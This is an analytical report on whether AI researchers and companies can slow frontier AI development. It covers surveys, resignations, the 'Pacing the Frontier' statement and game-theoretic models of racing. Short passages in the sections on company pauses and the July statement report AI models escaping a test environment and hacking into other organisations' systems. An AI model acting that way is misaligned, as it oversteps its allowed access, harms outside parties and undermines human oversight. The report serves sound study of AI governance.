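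Nearly half of AI experts feel they have little say over AI in their own lives. The survey question is about things like whether a bank or a doctor uses AI on them, so it doesn't show how much influence they think they have at work. For example, a senior engineer at OpenAI could be unable to avoid AI in customer service and still have considerable influence over the company's next model.

The UCL survey offers indirect evidence of how much influence researchers think they have. A majority of respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, which suggests that many academics feel others are in charge. But two-thirds said that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which suggests they think those people have at least some influence over them.

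Researchers who design these surveys have often assumed that AI researchers have influence. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They call AI researchers an influential group because of their work, advocacy and choice of employer. O'Donovan and colleagues started from the hypothesis that researchers have some power over AI's direction, but accept that private capital and national security may matter more.

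A small change to the AI Impacts question would help fill the gap. Half of the respondents could choose their preferred speed assuming that every project changes pace together, as in 2023, and the other half assuming that only their own employer does. If many more people in the first group favoured slowing down, competition would be a large part of what holds researchers back. A separate question could cover whether they think their employer would listen.

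## Interviews, essays and resignations: how researchers describe their lack of influence

Researchers at frontier AI companies mostly point to competition when they explain why they can't slow AI down. They say a company that slowed down alone would lose its lead to a less careful rival. Software engineers in other fields describe more immediate obstacles, such as managers who overrule them, bills, work visas and how easily employers can replace them. Interviews and personal statements describe this sense of influence in much more detail than surveys do. But most of the speakers chose to speak, so their accounts can't show what share of researchers feels the same.

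### Signatories of the 2023 pause letter

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated March 2023, asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. That spring, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first 100 signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people in person or on a call, ranging from retired academics to chief executives.

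Hardly any of them had expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, but valued it as a public statement that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Most of them wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Signing such a letter is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks a pause would work, or even wants one.

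The interviewees mainly blamed competition and mistrust for the speed of AI development. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who had spent a year at OpenAI, mentioned money, market forces and "incentives toward power". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust each other to do the same. Perilli also blamed personal ambition, arguing that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would not let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

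They disagreed about whether the letter could have any effect. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". He suspected that companies had slowed down a little because of it, though he admitted nobody could know.

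Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and acknowledge its "unabashed sampling bias". Most of the people they quote worked at universities, so they described the pressures on AI companies as outsiders. The sample also probably leaves out the people who feel most powerless, since someone who thinks nothing will help has little reason to sign a letter or answer an email about it.

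### Software engineers who object to their work

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) is a better study of what happens inside workplaces, and covers software engineers in general. Its online survey, run in summer 2022, asked engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, what they did about it, and what made acting easier or harder. The researchers advertised it on Twitter, on programming forums and at a developers' meetup. They received 115 responses from people with an average of 17 years' coding experience, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

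People's influence depended heavily on how much they asked for. One engineer reported an error in the safety simulations for construction cranes, and his employer immediately investigated and fixed it. The same engineer also objected to rounding off map coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some homeowners flood insurance. The client did not care, and a manager threatened to fire him, so he quit. Another interviewee worked for a payday lender and thought the whole business was wrong. He expected the founders to reply, "Alright, leave, I guess," so he saw no point in raising his objection.

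Building more capable models is a frontier AI company's main business, so asking it to slow down is closer to objecting to the business itself than to reporting a fault in a product. A researcher might easily get a bug fixed or a safety test added but still have no say over the release schedule.

Money was one of the main things that stopped people from acting. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to refuse work, and one could afford to leave only because of a life insurance payment after his father's death. Workers on American H-1B visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. Some interviewees feared bad references. After one raised a concern, a director told them that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". A friendly boss could also make it harder to object.

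Some engineers also thought refusing would change nothing. One turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He later felt it might have been better to take the job and do it badly. But a contractor heard that the client had cancelled a project after he resigned, and another interviewee believed his project could not have continued without him. An engineer working on hospital software told a manager to discipline or fire him, because he would not help rush out an update that might endanger patients. Management then reconsidered the update.

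Others got their way by giving a reason other than their actual concern. A researcher who worried about facial recognition argued that his team was too short-staffed to build a system for identifying strangers. He persuaded his managers to drop it and build one that only checked whether two photographs showed the same person. One interviewee thought joint ultimatums worked better than individual ones, because a company can't risk losing a large part of its staff. Yet hardly anyone mentioned unions, and the one person who had tried to organise colleagues had done so alone.

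Widder and colleagues point out that they recruited people who already had concerns, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time. Researchers at frontier AI companies are scarcer than most programmers, which should give them more bargaining power, but many also have more to lose in company shares.

Two other studies suggest that such concerns are common and that people may underestimate their influence. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes research from Oslo in which more than half of 421 developers regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene in their projects for ethical reasons but often did not realise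 how many ethical decisions they were making.

### Statements from OpenAI and Anthropic

Several prominent accounts from frontier companies appeared within a few days of each other in September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay dated 6 September, Pachocki (2026) explains that from about 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned, because its researchers believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He gives much the same reason for OpenAI's present focus on automated AI research, but says he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research.

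On this view, a company has to keep up to have any influence. The argument supports a careful company continuing, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it. If several do, they all speed up, each hoping to make the outcome safer.

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, which Rediff quotes, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Coxon called this a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", and wanted the main American companies to agree on a slower pace.

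Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means getting AI systems to act on the values their makers intend.

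Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said companies continue because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He was speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic.

Many shorter accounts come from the July statement on pacing AI development. Its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 76 personal comments from the 1,171 signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that slowing down would buy time but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Micah Carroll feared that competition between countries would leave less and less room for mistakes. Shantanu Jain, also of OpenAI, thought individual companies and countries had an interest in pushing ahead by default.

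Some comments were more about the pace of AI progress than about researchers' influence over it. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, described being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI was advancing, however often she updated her predictions. Her colleague Matthew Rahtz called the recent pace "a shock", even after three years of testing what AI systems can do. These comments are good evidence of concern and fit the record of experts who underestimated progress, but they don't show whether either researcher feels able to influence Google.

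### The reasons sorted

The table sorts the reasons by whose influence they limit.

| Reason for limited influence | Who gives it | Whose influence it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rival companies would continue | Coxon (on Anthropic's reasoning), Marks, Gao, Kuipers | A company's |
| Other countries would continue | Carroll, Jain | A company's or a government's |
| The employer would hire a replacement | Engineers in Widder and colleagues | An individual's |
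| Management decides | Engineers in Widder and colleagues | An individual's |
| Money, visas and careers make it costly to object | Engineers in Widder and colleagues | An individual's |
| No mechanism for slowing down together exists | *Pacing the Frontier* | Everyone's |

The AI researchers mostly explain why their companies can't slow the field, while the software engineers explain why they couldn't change their employers' minds. Either explanation could be right without the other. If Anthropic's leaders were willing to slow down whenever OpenAI did, a researcher at Anthropic might have plenty of influence inside the company and still be unable to affect the pace of AI. If the leaders were determined to win, an agreement with OpenAI would be hard to reach no matter how many researchers wanted one.

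There is much less evidence about how frontier companies treat employees who ask them to slow down, and Coxon's account doesn't settle the question. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026), Forlini complains that Coxon gave no example of leaders ignoring a warning. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He worried about what the company would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

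Researchers also disagree about how much foreign competition limits them. The Trump administration treats it as decisive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But Coxon thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about China and OpenAI, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the company has more room to slow down than its staff believe.

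The lack of a mechanism is a different obstacle, because it could affect even people who all want to slow down. They would still need to agree on what to limit and check that everyone was complying. The July statement asked the US government to support work on such tools. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it partly to create common knowledge that the industry may need them. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may feel less isolated once more than a thousand colleagues have said so publicly.

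### Researchers who think they have some influence

Many of the same people think they can have some influence. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. His promise is an exception, at least for a temporary halt, to The Next Web's conclusion from the September statements that "nobody believes they can unilaterally stop".

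OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed some of their work unilaterally. According to Nolan, both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had hacked into other organisations' systems during tests. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's essay, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. A company can evidently pause some work for a safety investigation and still compete to build more powerful models.

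Hubinger's decision to stay suggests that he thinks he can do more good inside Anthropic than outside it, though he does not make that argument in his reply to Coxon, as reported. Researchers can affect safety measures. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team before he resigned. In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*, he listed among his achievements there defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use. Such work can make a model safer to release without changing when the next one arrives. It may even bring a release forward if safety problems were delaying it.

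Coxon did not think researchers were powerless either. He urged them to "call for different conditions" rather than put their heads down on the grounds that "it's happening anyway". That appeal makes sense only if researchers have some collective influence, even if one resignation changes little. Coxon's departure removed one pretraining researcher from Anthropic, but it also gave him an audience he had not had as an employee. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini.

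### Who speaks, and from what position

The number of researchers who speak up isn't enough to estimate what proportion of all researchers agree with them. The 76 comments on the July statement come from about 6% of its signatories, and the website doesn't include the others' reasons for signing. Nor can we tell from one public resignation whether 50 colleagues privately agreed or 2,000 did.

It is also hard to tell which departures are protests. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who had worked on safety, alignment or ethics at OpenAI and had left by mid-August, including Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment. People leave because of reorganisations, better offers and exhaustion as well as disagreements over safety. Some who disagree stay because they need the salary or the visa, or because they think they can do more from inside.

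Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He offered no figures, but the July signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their seniority makes their testimony harder to interpret. They know their companies' plans better than almost anyone, so they can judge well what competition allows. But they also have far more influence than an ordinary researcher, and the belief that only governments or joint agreements can slow AI gives them an excuse to carry on.

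Signing the statement was probably not very defiant either, at least at OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The statement asked for government help with future tools and did not ask any employer to slow down now. An employee who signed it might be much less willing to challenge a manager over a particular training run.

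### The charge that the warnings are marketing

When an AI company's staff warn that AI could destroy humanity, they also imply that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan, so its staff had a financial interest in impressing investors. Coxon anticipated this objection in his post, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and adding that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

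Anthropic employees had to stay for six months before they owned their shares outright, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing that company of recklessness was unlikely to raise their value. His reply is a strong answer to the claim that he was promoting Anthropic, but it doesn't apply to colleagues such as Hubinger and Marks, who still worked there.

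Critics also questioned the motives of those who signed the July statement. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed it, insists in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said.

Giving up money shows that a person believes a warning, but the warning can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

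Other critics objected that Coxon was too vague. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "fomenting fear" without proof of any specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed no non-public information. The criticism is fair if the question is whether Anthropic broke its own rules, but Coxon's main complaint was that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to go too fast, which can be true without any misconduct. His case would have been much stronger with an example of a decision that Anthropic had rushed because of a rival. Forlini still saw some value in the post, because its lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak without having to prove everything.

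The companies' lobbying raises a more serious doubt about their public statements. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In his essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety standards and suggested that outside auditors could enforce them. Either he and the company's lobbyists had different kinds of audit in mind, or he has limited influence over what OpenAI asks of governments.

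## Game theory: why an actor who wants to slow down may not do so alone

A company can want every AI company to slow down and still have good reason not to slow down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers two explanations. Racing may be the company's best choice whatever its rivals do, in which case building trust won't solve the problem. Or the company may be willing to slow down with its rivals but not trust them enough to go first, which building trust can solve.

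### Two games between two companies

Suppose two equally matched companies must each choose to race or to pace. The numbers below, invented to illustrate the logic, show how good each result is for a company, counting both its profits and the danger from AI.

| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies pace | 3 | 3 |
| The company races and its rival paces | 4 | 2.5 |
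| The company paces and its rival races | 1 | 1 |
| Both companies race | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always the better choice for each company. A company that races gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Axios called the AI companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

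The assurance game differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which drops to 2.5 because the danger falls on the racer too. Neither company gains by speeding up when both are pacing, or by slowing down alone when both are racing, so both situations are stable.

A company's choice then depends on q, the probability that its rival will pace:

Pacing: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Racing: 2.5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

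Pacing is better only if q, the probability that the rival paces, is above two thirds. A company that is 60% sure its rival will pace expects a payoff of 2.2 from pacing and 2.3 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both pace. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 2 + 2q, which is always 1 more than pacing, so racing is better however much the company trusts its rival.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and a slowdown fails when even one keeps racing, the company must be about 90% sure that each rival will slow down to be two-thirds sure that all four will.

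### Common knowledge, conditional commitments and verification

Two companies in the assurance game may both want to pace, and even know this about each other, but still race. Company A may suspect that B doubts A's intentions and will race to protect itself, which gives A a reason to race too. Common knowledge removes this doubt and so can raise q. It doesn't guarantee a slowdown, because joint racing is still stable. The companies also need to agree on when and how to start pacing. In the prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge only confirms that the other side will race.

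A conditional commitment removes the risk of pacing alone. Suppose each company can sign a binding promise to pace if the other signs too. Signing yields 3 if the rival signs and 2 if it doesn't, while refusing always yields 2. Signing is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that the rival will sign. This holds in both games as long as nobody can break the promise. If a company in the prisoner's dilemma can sign and then race in secret while its rival paces, it gets 4, so each company again has a reason to race.

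Verification makes secret racing less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a company that races secretly, and its rival then races too, cutting the cheater's payoff from 4 to 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating then has an expected payoff of 4 − 2d, which is less than the 3 from pacing if d is above one half. Verification also protects the honest company. If it notices a racing rival early enough to get a payoff of 1.8 rather than 1, then in the assurance game it needs to be only 29% confident that the rival will pace, down from 67%.

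*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) supports the point about early detection with a more detailed model. Two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are stable, and at high risk pacing is stable but all-out racing is not. Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up.

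A company can lose little by slowing down first. In one of the paper's examples at intermediate risk, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing against a rival that never slows down, and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. Pacing earns only 1.5% less, but a company that cares only about profit would still race.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that companies keep internal before release. The longer a rival must wait to see them, the larger the lead a company can build by cheating. At intermediate risk, joint pacing can survive only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay.

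Faster monitoring can also make companies less willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies that can stop permanently but learn only after a delay whether a rival has stopped. In one example, each company puts the chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop at only about 8%. Both may still stop immediately if news of a rival's stopping takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each company would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will quickly follow.

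Such a low level of trust is enough in this example because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. The two-thirds threshold in the assurance game also depends on the payoffs chosen for it, and real companies might need much more trust or much less.

### Conditions that make cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. The paper is about whether companies invest enough in safety, but its reasoning also applies to speed, because much of what companies give up by investing in safety is time.

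| Condition | What it means | What can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company is more confident that the others will cooperate | Openness about plans and actions |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low advantage | Exploiting others' restraint gains less | Fines and liability for harm |
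| Shared downside | Mutual failure to cooperate is worse | Customers who avoid unsafe products |

If a is the payoff when both pace, b when a company paces alone, c when it races alone and d when both race, the trust needed in an assurance game is

(d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c))

With the numbers above, this is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Raising a or b, or lowering c or d, by half a point reduces it to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, more trust doesn't help until c falls below a. A fine of more than 1 for racing would be enough, if the authorities could reliably impose it.

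Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't all cut corners on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, even if it causes a hundred times as much damage. Society could therefore be much better off with a slowdown even if the companies, each considering only its own losses, were in a prisoner's dilemma.

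Repeated dealings make cooperation more likely, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But real companies may disagree about what counts as cheating. If one of them delays a model by two months and then releases a stronger one, its rivals may not know whether it was slowing down or still racing.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

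Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so if μ is 2, a difference in skill can be worth up to twice as much.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, at an average cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

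s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Precautions therefore fall as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises, and increase when skill matters more.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races and shows the probability of disaster.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
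|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. More information usually makes teams less safe, but the last row shows an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, though it is still safer for them to know nothing.

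This is consistent with the case for verification. Knowing how capable a rival is can intensify a race, but verification can help to end one by confirming that the rival has kept a promise. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses, it gave companies a measure they might use in a future agreement, but it also showed rivals how far it had got.

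The model has only one winner and one finishing line, and the teams can't make deals or respond to each other over time. It also limits how bad a disaster can be. At enmity 0.5, for example, a team values a rival's victory halfway between its own victory and a disaster. Teams that thought extinction was far worse than the model allows would take more precautions than the table implies.

### "If I leave, someone else will do it"

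Employees often apply similar reasoning to themselves. A researcher may think that quitting would achieve nothing because the company would hire a replacement. The size of the effect can be written as

effect of leaving = the person's contribution × the share that is not replaced

Suppose a researcher's work would bring the next model forward by four days. If the researcher leaves and a replacement does 90% as much, the model arrives 0.4 days later, or about ten hours. If the company can recover only a quarter of the work, the delay is three days.

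The effect is small when the work is routine and many qualified people want the job, and larger when few people have the skill, hiring takes months or the project is at a critical stage. The software engineers interviewed by Widder and colleagues had seen both outcomes.

The share of departing researchers that a company can't replace also depends on how many leave. Suppose 100 researchers are thinking of quitting and the company could find 60 equally good replacements. If all 100 leave, it loses the work of 40 people. But each researcher who considers leaving alone correctly concludes that the company would find a full replacement. If they all act on that conclusion, nobody leaves, even though the company couldn't have replaced them all.

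A researcher who quits may slow their employer without slowing the field. If the employer hires a replacement from a rival company, the rival then has a vacancy to fill, so the loss to the field depends on who fills the last job in the chain. A researcher who leaves for a rival may not slow the field at all, while one who moves into safety research may do good that the formula doesn't include. Researchers may also become easier to replace as AI does more of the research.

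A company can make the same argument about its rivals, but it is more convincing from a follower than from a leader. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on the most advanced AI, so a company in second place doesn't directly reduce the danger by stopping. A company with a six-month lead could delay progress beyond the most advanced AI by about six months if it stopped and its rival continued at the same speed, but it would lose its lead.

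### Whether AI is an arms race

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about extinction had dismissed a slowdown too easily. She points out that many of them were willing to spend a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence but thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She doesn't claim to know that slowing down is right, but she thinks the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserves serious work.

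Grace gives many examples of societies holding back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have also avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement. But few of these technologies offered the kind of military advantage that people expect from AI, and several countries did build nuclear weapons, which offered a large military advantage.

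She also questions whether the incentives are really those of an arms race. In her version of an arms race, building costs 1 and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. If that chance is p, building alone yields 9 − 20p, compared with 0 if both hold back. Three situations follow:

- Below a 45% chance of destruction, building is always the better choice, as in an ordinary arms race.
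- Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, as in the assurance game.
- Above 90%, building is a mistake even if the other player builds.

Grace uses 50% as an example, and at that level a player must be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back. She stresses that the numbers are made up. The 45% threshold assumes that extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is five times as bad, holding back together becomes stable above 15%. Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether AI is an arms race if one fears defeat more.

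Grace's 2023 article for Time compares AI developers to people on thin ice, each tempted to run for the riches on the far shore because someone clumsier might run first. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) adds that companies' haste doesn't prove that haste is in their interest, just as a city that sees its neighbours bringing in wooden horses still has to ask what is inside its own.

The case for racing rests mainly on the value of being ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of this view, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. Grace's game shows why this argument can persuade even someone who takes the danger seriously. If the other side is certain to build, building is the better choice at any risk below 90%, and making extinction five times as bad doesn't change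 that figure. This is partly because the chance of disaster in her game is the same with two builders as with one. If a second racer adds to the danger, the case for joining is weaker.

Others may favour racing because they think the risk is small. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe each expect 68 times their chance of avoiding disaster. If the risk is below about 13%, both do better by being unsafe, so they have no reason to want an agreement.

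In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticise the case for racing by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side initially gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. They reduce the payoff for joint racing to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a small lead may not bring dominance and a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

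They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but only because it now ties with holding back if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so anyone with the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back would race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their other two arguments, that restraint makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

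Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for countries to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Applied to two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give these results:

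- If a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, either joint racing or a joint moratorium is stable, so trust decides.
- Above 8.9 times, each country should stop even if the other races.

If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. When one country is far ahead in ability, it may be willing to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it.

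### What would settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. A slower pace helps a lot if safety researchers mainly need time, but it helps less if they need to study the most advanced models, as some advocates of racing argue. Researchers could look for evidence by checking which past safety advances depended on access to a new model and which could have come earlier.

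The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. If rivals can copy or steal a new model within months, racing while others hold back yields little, and the assurance game becomes more plausible. The prisoner's dilemma becomes more plausible if automated research lets the leader pull steadily further ahead. The time competitors take to match each new model is therefore evidence of which game applies, though a sudden acceleration could make the past a poor guide.

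Companies' statements about their preferences are less informative. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Hassabis's answer fits the assurance game if it was sincere, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to pause.

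A company would gain from joint pacing in both games, so signing a binding, verified agreement would not show which one it was in. But if it refused to sign even though it trusted the enforcement and thought the terms fair, that would suggest it preferred a race to a joint slowdown and had never been held back by a lack of trust.

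## Case record: petitions, resignations and other joint action by researchers

Researchers who can't change a company's course alone can try together, by signing petitions, refusing work, resigning or organising as employees. Such action has sometimes changed a particular project or policy, but there is no clear case in which it slowed a frontier company's development of more capable models. The most prominent recent joint effort, the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, did not ask any company to slow down.

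### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

The statement appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" to do so.

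The signatories don't ask any company to pause or any government to limit AI training. They also don't specify what the tools would be, how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used them, or who would decide. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories. He said they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later.

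Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. OpenAI helped word the statement, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their employers.

### Who signed

A launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, although OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Some may have feared for their careers or just wanted privacy. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists, the named signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

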